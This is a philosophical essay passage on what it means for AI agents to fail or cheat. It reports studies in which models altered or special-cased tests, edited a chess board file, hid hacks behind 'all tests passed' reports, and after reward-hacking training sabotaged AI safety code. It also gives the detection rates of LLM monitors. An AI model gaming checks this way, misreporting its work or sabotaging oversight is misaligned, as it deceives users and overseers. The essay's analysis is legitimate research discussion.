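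When the researchers gave models a way to report a faulty task to a person and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%. The option had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The drop for GPT-5 suggests that it often cheated because it had no acceptable way to give up. A person who cheated for that reason might be blamed less, but the same runs would still have broken the specification.

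ImpossibleBench gives an objective-defined criterion for cheating, and no judge has to examine a run to apply it. But as with baseball's automated strike zone, people made decisions earlier, including that the specification outranked the tests. A language model altered the tests to contradict the specification. For SWE-bench, the researchers checked that neither a known correct solution nor an unchanged program would pass the altered tests, and removed the 8.8% of one-off alterations and 3.4% of conflicting ones that failed this check. They could not check the LiveCodeBench tasks this way because those have no standard solutions. If an altered test still agreed with the specification, an honest pass would count as cheating.

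The criterion also detects only successful cheating. A model that tries to get round the tests and fails gets the same score as one that never tried to cheat. The criterion works only on impossible tasks, because on an ordinary task a pass may come from good code or from a trick, and the score is the same either way.

### Correct answers that fail

Automatic tests can also reject correct solutions. In 2024, OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, an improved selection of SWE-bench problems. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* noted that the original unit tests could reject correct solutions because they were often too specific, or even unrelated to the problem. For example, a test might require an error message to use particular wording that the problem never mentioned.

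In February 2026, OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified, the improved set, still had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of the whole set, had such tests. The proportion may well be lower among the remaining problems, which models failed less often.

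When a model's working repair fails such a test, the official result is wrong, as Jim Joyce's call was, because the repair meets the standard the test was meant to capture.

### Reviewers that are not human

A score can be wrong in both directions, so CAISI examines the record of what a model did. It has too many records for people to read them all. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes giving the records to several language models, along with a list of known kinds of cheating, examples of what to include and exclude, and information about the intended solution. Each reviewing model gives its reasons and a confidence score from 1 to 10. CAISI averages the scores and reports cases that average at least 5.

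CAISI says that human reviewers validated every instance of successful cheating it reported, but that its detection tool may have missed others. Zhong and his co-authors could measure how much such tools miss because they used impossible tasks, where they already knew which runs were cheating. Language-model monitors detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on the simpler tasks but only 42% to 65% on those from SWE-bench.

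So a non-human reviewer can apply a standard for cheating, sometimes well. The human check is better explained by people's knowledge of what they wrote the tests to measure than by a need for a person to have the last word. A language model with the same knowledge would be as good a judge, and a better one than a tired official who misread the record.

### Editing the chessboard

The hardest cases are those in which the instructions leave the standard unclear. In a 2025 study, Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI systems, told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, a much stronger chess program. The models could run commands on the computer that hosted the game, and some edited the file that recorded the board, which gave them a winning position. Palisade presented this as specification gaming, and many news reports called it cheating.

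A critic in an online discussion objected that editing a game file is often innocent. A programmer may do it to check that Stockfish resigns when it should, and a player may do it to practise finishing a won game. It becomes cheating in a contest that people understand as a test of chess skill. If someone locked you in a room and said the only way out was to defeat a chess engine, nobody would call you a cheat for altering the board. The models had an unusual amount of access, a prompt that encouraged them to look around, and an instruction to win against an opponent they probably could not beat, so the critic thought they could reasonably have taken the task for a puzzle that happened to involve chess.

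One of the study's co-authors accepted that the set-up was somewhat ambiguous but thought editing the file was closer to cheating, because chess nearly always has well-defined rules, the models know them, and most models did not edit the file under the default instructions. The critic replied that the rules of chess are the same everywhere, so a model cannot use them to work out whether it is in a game of chess or in a puzzle that includes a chessboard.

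The critic is right that having a rulebook or a chessboard does not by itself put any rules in force, as the example of the thousand-clause rulebook in the village club's drawer showed. The other models' behaviour shows that the prompt could be read as a request for an ordinary game, but not that this was the only sensible reading. The locked room is a poor comparison, though, because a prisoner has an urgent reason to get out and owes the jailer nothing. If an employer asked an employee to win a game of chess and she rewrote the board, she would at least have to explain herself.

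Another participant complained that nobody had applied the critic's standard to earlier cases. Researchers had described the CoastRunners boat as gaming its reward because it could earn reward without achieving the intended goal, and they hadn't suggested that it was malicious or should have known better. The critic answered with the example of landscapers told to clear up a mess of branches. If they also demolish a clean white gazebo, something is wrong with how they take instructions, but if they clear away an unlabelled sculpture made of branches, we learn only that the owner gives bad instructions.

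Each of them was partly right, because they were discussing different words. Specification gaming requires only a measure that the agent satisfied and a goal that it missed, so a badly worded prompt can produce it without any fault in the model. Cheating requires a rule that applied to the model. The study also illustrates that whether a model failed is a separate question from whether it cheated. On Suits's account of games, nobody wins at chess by rewriting the board, so if "win" meant "win at chess", the models that did so failed, whether or not they cheated. If it meant "make the program record a win", they succeeded.

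The co-author suggested gathering more evidence by asking models how they had interpreted the rules, and by testing prompts that spelled out the rules or told the models not to cheat. Testing clearer prompts is probably better, since AISI found that models' accounts of their own behavior are unreliable. If a model edited the board after being explicitly told to play only legal moves, the critic's objection would be much weaker.

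### When there is no score

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has objected that people now use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" for almost any bad behaviour of this kind. In the traditional sense, the behaviour has to score highly on some objective. The boat, for example, got more points by circling the lagoon. But suppose a programmer asks a model to fix some code, and it deletes the test that the code was failing. Nobody is scoring the model, the programmer is not pleased, and deleting a test does not fix code even on the most literal reading. If the programmer had also written "Don't cheat", the model would have done the opposite of what the specification required.

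Byrnes suggested alternatives such as "lying and cheating" or "loophole-finding". He also proposed a longer phrase that describes the behaviour as something a model generalised from training that had rewarded cheating. The longer phrase has the advantage of making explicit a hypothesis that the usual terms only imply, and that might be false.

His view fits the formal definition. The only standard here is what the programmer wanted, and the model did not meet it. Reward hacking would also require a second standard by which the model did well. The model therefore failed, and perhaps disobeyed, but it did not hack a reward. "Cheating" fits better than "reward hacking" here because it requires a rule rather than a score.

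A researcher who uses the terms more broadly replied that we should be able to call something specification gaming without finding out whether a score was used in training. In his view, it should be enough that the behaviour scores highly on a test but is not what the test's designer wanted. He was less sure about cases with no test, where it is unclear what the proxy would be. This seems a sensible place to draw the line, since even a test that is not used for training provides a second standard besides what the designer wanted.

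*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines an action as specification gaming if the model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. In one of the paper's eight settings, a model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty. The scoring program checks only that there is an answer in the right format for every article. A model that invents a summary for the empty file gets full marks, though most people would call that dishonest whatever the score. In another setting, the instructions reveal that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. A model that chooses this answer has gamed the specification under the definition, but one could object that the instructions told it which answer would score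 best.

Every model the researchers tested gamed at least some of the time in most settings. To investigate where the behaviour comes from, they compared four pairs of models in which the second had received further reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The second model gamed more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. This fits the hypothesis that Byrnes wanted people to state, but does not establish it. The researchers point out that the models may have learned to exploit faulty rewards during training, or may have generalised from training in which they did nothing wrong. Some of the earlier models were also too weak to complete the more complicated tasks, so they had fewer chances to cheat.

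## Artificial agents with standards of their own

People supplied every standard in the tests of AI systems, whether as a reward function, a specification or an unstated wish. A model could fail without a human standard only if it had a standard of its own, as a dog does when it jumps for a ball. Most philosophical discussion of what it takes to have such a standard is about living things, so organisms are a good place to start.

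### Norms that living things set

In *A Vital Rationalist*, a selection of his writings, the French philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem (2000) calls life "a normative activity", meaning that living things establish norms and do not merely conform to them. He criticises a philosophical dictionary for apparently taking it for granted that biological facts get their value only from the person who describes them. He accepts that a body poisoned by its own waste obeys the laws of chemistry as strictly as a healthy one, but argues that an organism, unlike a stone, resists some of the conditions it meets. Its blood clots and its tissues form scars. In his view, doctors extend an effort that the patient's body has already begun.

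He denied attributing human thoughts to cells. He claimed only that a creature can treat a condition as bad without judging it to be bad. This view does not depend on ancestry, unlike the view that natural selection gives organs their functions. Swampman would have norms from his first minute, because his blood would clot if he cut himself. The view is therefore easier to apply to machines, which have no ancestors in the relevant sense.

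But blood also clots inside coronary arteries, where it can kill. To call this a failure, Canguilhem has to take the organism's preservation as the norm, and somebody could ask why preservation is the norm rather than clotting.

### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), try to answer this by looking at how an organism is put together. They set three conditions for being an agent:

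- Individuality: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, so that no observer has to draw the boundary.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system actively changes how it interacts with its surroundings.
- Normativity: the system regulates this activity by norms that it generates.

A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions. It makes and repairs its own membrane, it drives its own swimming, and its swimming helps maintain the chemical processes that make it up. If it keeps swimming the wrong way, those processes stop and it dies. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore think it can fail, whereas planets cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. A ball that settles at the bottom of a bowl has reached an equilibrium, but a bacterium in complete chemical equilibrium with its surroundings would be dead. Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) accordingly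 describes agents as systems in which goals replace equilibria and norms replace laws.

Other cases meet only some of the conditions. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but no norm of hers directs them. A creature can also have a standard of its own without being the one who acts on it. A kitten needs to stay within a certain range of temperatures, for example, but its mother keeps it warm. If she left and the kitten froze, the outcome would be bad by the kitten's standard, but not because of anything the kitten did badly.

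If this account is right, the bacterium is an evaluator in the source sense, and failure does not require a human. The norm is still only formal. The way the bacterium maintains itself makes swimming away from food a failure for it, but does not by itself give anyone a reason to help it. Also, not all of a creature's standards concern its survival. A well-fed dog that tries to catch a ball and misses has failed, even though it has lost nothing it needs.

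The conditions do not mention being alive, as Tomczyk observes in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, a paper on whether groups, or people and machines working together, can be agents. Barandiaran and colleagues also allow that a network of habits might sustain itself as a metabolism does. A machine could therefore qualify in principle.

### Does a trained model qualify?

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the conditions to large language models such as ChatGPT and conclude that the models are not autonomous agents. The models fail the individuality and normativity conditions and partly fail the asymmetry condition.

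The individuality condition is the clearest. A company produces a model and stores it as a file of numbers. The model's conversations do not create or repair that file, and in ordinary use they do not change it. Asymmetry is more debatable. A chatbot waits for someone to write to it, but a model with access to a computer may work for hours, choosing which files to open and which programs to run. This gives it considerable control over what it encounters next, although a person usually started it.

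An AI model's norms come from developers, who write the reward function, and users, who write the requests. Barandiaran and colleagues say that researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it only optimises "an externally fixed function". This does not exclude children, who get most of their norms from adults, because Barandiaran and colleagues accept that a person can take over a norm from society and make it her own. They add that her success or failure then has some effect on her. An AI model is in a similar position during training, because its scores change its weights. After training, ruining a piece of work leaves the model unchanged.

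That is a good reason to doubt that a failure is bad for the model, but a weaker reason to doubt that the model failed by a standard that was guiding it. When Anscombe's shopper has bought margarine instead of the butter on his list, he changes what is in his basket and leaves the list alone. Similarly, a model that runs its code, gets an error and rewrites the code is changing the code to fit the test. The groundsman's ball had no such standard guiding it. If a model stops with the error still there, it has fallen short of what it was working towards, even if it has nothing to lose.

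A thermostat also adjusts the room to match its setting, but nobody thinks the setting is the thermostat's own standard, since the owner chose it. A model would have a better claim to its own standard if it kept working towards something its makers had not chosen.

### Aims built into agency

Some philosophers, called constitutivists, think that every agent has certain aims merely because it is an agent, since these aims are part of what makes something an action. Christine Korsgaard argues in *Self-Constitution* (2009) that to act is to make oneself into a single author of what one does. An action that leaves the agent divided against herself is defective as an action, much as a house that lets in the rain is defective as a house. In David Velleman's version, agents aim to make sense to themselves, so they tend to do what they would understand themselves as doing.

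Suppose a coding model writes that it will not edit the tests and then edits them. If Velleman is right and the model is an agent, it has fallen short by making its own conduct harder to understand. This would be true even if the user were delighted with the edit.

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objected that the aims supposed to be part of agency cannot explain why anyone ought to do anything. He imagined a "shmagent", which resembles an agent but lacks those aims. If Korsgaard tells the shmagent that its movements are not really actions, it can reply that it does not care whether they are. Similarly, people who ignore the rules of chess are not playing chess, but they may have no reason to play chess instead.

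Constitutivists have answered that the chess comparison fails because nobody can opt out of agency. Even asking whether to be an agent is an action. Enoch thinks this does not help, since a person who could never leave a chess game might still have no reason to try to win it. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues instead that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if there is no reason to be an agent. This is plausible in other cases. A woman may have had no reason to become a mother, but once she is one, she has reasons to feed her child.

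Enoch's objection is about authority, so an agent that acts in a divided or unintelligible way may still have missed a formal standard. But the shmagent raises a practical difficulty about artificial systems. A model might produce plans and explanations just like an agent's without having the aim that Korsgaard or Velleman describes, in which case their standards would not apply to it. To find out what standard a particular model has, we have to look at what guides it.

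### Reward as the standard

The reward function seems an obvious candidate, because developers write it down and training adjusts the model to score well on it. The AI researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that trained agents will generally not aim at reward. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reward changes an agent by strengthening the processes that led to the reward.
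2. In an agent that gets reward for putting trash in a can, those processes are mostly about trash.
3. So training makes the agent more inclined to put trash away.
4. It does not thereby make the agent want reward.

Suppose this agent later finds out that a person gives it reward by pressing a button. It could press the button itself, but training has strengthened its tendency to deal with trash, and pressing the button would not put any trash away. Turner compares the agent to a person who knows that a drug would be intensely rewarding but does not take it.

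Turner argues that agents need not aim at reward, even though training selects for those that get a lot of it. He points out that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, yet animals do not generally aim at that. He adds that if an agent gets reward only by reaching a goal that is also the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for getting reward. He limits the argument to certain training methods and does not claim that reward can never be an agent's aim. He also notes that he had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model.

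The second step is less secure for language models because it assumes that a model earns reward by doing the task. If a coding model can also earn reward by fooling the tests, training may strengthen processes that are about the tests. Such a model also starts out knowing a great deal about graders from what it has read. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) examined 467 runs in which coding agents had cheated on impossible tasks. In 163 of them, the agent considered in its reasoning whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice.

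Even this does not show that the agents wanted a high score for its own sake. A pupil may study the marking scheme closely because he wants to leave school. Turner's main point, that we cannot learn an agent's aims just by reading its reward function, still holds.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still avoided obstacles well, so it had not simply become incompetent.

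This agent could not read, so it had no instructions. The nearest equivalent is what its designers wanted. The table compares four possible runs, given that touching the coin ends the level:

| What happens | Reward: get the coin | Designers' wish: get the coin | Learned goal: reach the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is at the end, and the agent reaches it | Success | Success | Success |
| The agent runs past the coin to the end | Failure | Failure | Success |
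| The agent hits the coin by chance halfway | Success | Success | Failure |
| The agent falls into a pit | Failure | Failure | Failure |

The researchers were worried about the second row. The third is more useful here, because the agent fails by a standard that no person holds. The game awards the points and the designers get what they wanted, but if the agent's goal was to reach the end, it stopped too early. Nobody chose that goal, although the agent learned it from levels that people built.

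The agent may not have had a goal. Every reward it received in training fitted both "get the coin" and "reach the end", just as the adding machine's past answers fitted both addition and quaddition. Moving the coin ruled out "get the coin", but "reach the end" and "keep going right" both still fit, and other descriptions may too. Further tests can narrow these down, and unlike Kripke's sceptic, researchers can also look inside the network for something that represents one goal and not another.

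In 2023, Mini, Turner and colleagues studied an agent trained to find cheese in mazes and found that it pursued several goals depending on the context. They identified eleven parts of the network that tracked where the cheese was, and could partly control where the agent went by altering them. This is evidence that something inside the network guides the agent. The study also suggests that an agent may have no single learned goal, in which case some runs will be neither clear successes nor clear failures by its own standards.

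Language models also take instructions. A user's instruction is the user's standard whether or not the model follows it. It becomes the model's standard too if it guides what the model does. A model can follow one part of an instruction while something else from its training overrides the rest.

### Knowing the rule

The CoinRun agent failed by the designers' standard, but it did not cheat. It broke no rule, and nothing suggests that it could have understood one. For language models, one of these can be true without the other, so it matters whether cheating requires an agent to understand the rule or to be bound by it.

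The hedge maze example suggests that cheating requires both being bound by a rule and knowing about it. A runner who signs the entry sheet without reading the notice, then climbs a hedge believing that any route is allowed, has broken a rule that bound him. He may have been careless, but he did not cheat, because he did not know the rule. The postman would not be cheating if he climbed the same hedge, even if he had read the notice, because the rule does not bind him.

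There is now fairly good evidence that some models understand the rules they break. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 took shortcuts in programming tests. For example, when it had to make a program faster, it found and returned the answer that the scoring code had already computed. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its solutions had followed the user's intentions, it answered no every time.

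So o3 could classify the shortcut correctly when asked, but that does not prove that anything in the model had classified it that way while it was working. The reasoning an agent writes during a task is better evidence, though an imperfect record. Ozer and Nti had two language models read this reasoning from their 467 cheating runs. In 454 runs, both judged that the agent had recognised that a test contradicted the specification, and in 161, both judged that it had called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating. The analysis is exploratory because they designed it after reading the transcripts.

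General questions about honesty are less informative. In another part of the same study, the model GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut in 200 imaginary dilemmas, but it cheated in 103 of 120 impossible tasks. Together, seven models favoured the shortcut in only 1 of 700 answers when they answered as themselves, but in 64 of 700 when they were instructed to assume human impulses. Their answers seem to reflect the role suggested by the question as much as any settled policy.

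### Being bound by it

It is harder to say whether a rule binds a model. Unlike the climber, who signed an entry sheet, a model never agrees to be tested, but consent is probably not necessary. A pupil whose parents make her sit an exam has not really agreed to its rules, yet she cheats if she hides notes in her sleeve. She differs from the groundsman's ball because she can follow the rule and other people are relying on her to do so.

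Ozer and Nti provide some evidence that models can meet the first requirement. Their coding tasks were impossible in the same way as those in ImpossibleBench, because one of the five tests contradicted the specification. The instructions told the agents to follow the specification but made passing every test the condition for acceptance. The researchers later repeated the experiment but told the agents that the specification took priority and that they should report the conflict. None of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 runs.

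This shows that the models were able to leave the test failing. It also weakens the case against them in the original runs, where the instructions did not specify which demand took priority. An agent that rewrote its program to pass the bad test obeyed one instruction at the expense of another. This defense is weaker for agents that edited the test file, because the instructions plainly prohibited that.

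Some agents also concealed what they had done. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote a correct search program, added a line that returned the wrong answer for the exact input in the bad test, and reported that all tests passed. The report was true but misled anyone relying on the specification. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, usually broke the specification too, but in 70 of its 83 cheating runs it explained the conflict clearly. The researchers call this "disclosed cheating", though many people would hesitate to call an employee a cheat if she made a questionable choice and said so.

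### When the shortcut is allowed

If cheating depends on a rule, permitting an act should be able to stop it from counting as cheating. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025), researchers at Anthropic tested how permission affects a model. They gave a model documents describing ways to trick coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where the tricks worked. One trick was to make a program stop early with a signal that meant every test had passed.

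After the model learned to use the tricks, it began to misbehave in ways training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for an AI safety project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. They then repeated the training with one line of the model's standing instructions changed to present reward hacking as acceptable or even desirable. The model still used the tricks more than 99% of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

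The model performed much the same acts for the same reward in both versions, but its later behaviour depended on whether the instructions had treated those acts as wrong. The researchers' explanation is that the text the model learned from associates cheating with other kinds of bad behaviour, so strengthening one strengthens the others, and permission weakens the link. This explanation doesn't require the first model to have come to regard itself as a cheat. The effect of the instructions is some evidence that the model could distinguish a forbidden shortcut from a permitted one, but not evidence that it cared about fairness.

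People still set the rule in this experiment and gave the permission. Cheating without a human standard would require a rule that people didn't set. Suppose that two artificial agents share a computer and agree, unprompted by any person, that each will use it for half the day. One then reports that it has stopped but secretly continues. If each can follow the agreement and is relying on the other to do so, the other agent has been let down in much the way that the honest runners were. The agents made this agreement themselves, even though their original goals may have come from people. An agent on its own could perhaps cheat by breaking a rule it had set itself, like the woman who looks under a card at solitaire, though it is as doubtful that this counts as cheating for a machine as it is for her.

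### A robot that changed its hand

People accuse machines of cheating without first settling these questions. In a 2010 Yale study by Short, Hart, Vu and Scassellati, *No Fair!! An Interaction with a Cheating Robot*, people played rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot. In one version the robot sometimes lost a round but announced that it had won. In another it saw the player's hand, changed its own to the winning one and claimed the round. Players tended to interpret the false announcement as a malfunction and the changed hand as cheating.

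The robot moved more when it changed its hand, which might have made it seem more alive. A 2015 follow-up by Litoiu, Ullman and colleagues controlled for this by having the robot change its hand in every version, sometimes to win and sometimes to tie or lose. The 83 participants were more likely to report the change, and far more likely to protest, when it turned a loss into a win. Like the participants in the card experiments of Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby, they seem to have been sensitive to someone gaining an improper advantage.

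These findings are about people and do not show that the robot cheated. The researchers had arranged both the false announcement and the changed hand. The announcement was therefore not what Turing called an error of functioning. Changing the hand was not cheating if the robot was only carrying out a sequence and had no grasp of the game. Players relied on signs of purpose that are usually reliable in human opponents. A language model gives many more such signs because it writes out plans and reasons, and some of these may be equally misleading.

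### Blame and description

Even if a model has cheated, that does not mean anyone should blame it. Few people would blame a hostage for cheating her kidnapper at cards, given her reasons. With a model, it is also unclear what one would be blaming. The conversation in which it cheated may be over, and the same weights may be running thousands of others in which it has behaved well. Blame between people is partly a way of getting them to recognise a wrong and do better, but a model may apologise without any change to its weights, and its developers can change them whether or not it apologises.

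Developers and users are often better targets for blame than the model, because they could have prevented the result if training rewarded a trick or the instructions contradicted each other. The single clarification in Ozer and Nti's experiment accomplished more than any amount of reproach is likely to. The word "cheated" can still be accurate, but people who use it should also ask who set the model the task.

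Saying which standard the model missed, and what it had registered about that standard, is more accurate than saying only that it cheated or failed. "The agent cheated" could describe Gemini's hidden line, Kimi's open departure from the specification, or a shortcut that the agent took for a legitimate solution. "It recognised that the test was wrong, wrote a special case to pass it, and told the user only that all tests passed" leaves much less to guess. Similarly, saying that the CoinRun agent failed to find the coin is misleading if it suggests that the agent was looking for it.

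### Agents that judge one another

Ozer and Nti used GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7 as judges, so GPT-5.6 judged some of its own runs. They counted a finding only when both judges agreed, which reduces the risk of a model favouring itself. GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the answers to the imaginary dilemmas. A doctoral student coded 141 of those answers without seeing the models' verdicts, and agreed with both models every time on whether the answer chose the shortcut or the honest option. Models can evidently apply a human standard to one another quite well.

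But agreement is reassuring only if the judges have learned the right standard. Two judges trained on CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the end might both learn to approve any run that reached the end. They would then both approve an agent that ran past the coin to the end, and both would be wrong by the designers' standard. Nobody could detect the error from their agreement, so someone would have to test them on a level with the coin in a different place.

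But the human standard is not always the one that matters. If a third artificial agent knew the agreement between the two sharing a computer, it could correctly judge that one had cheated. An engineer who saw only that the computer was busy all day might conclude that everything was working properly.
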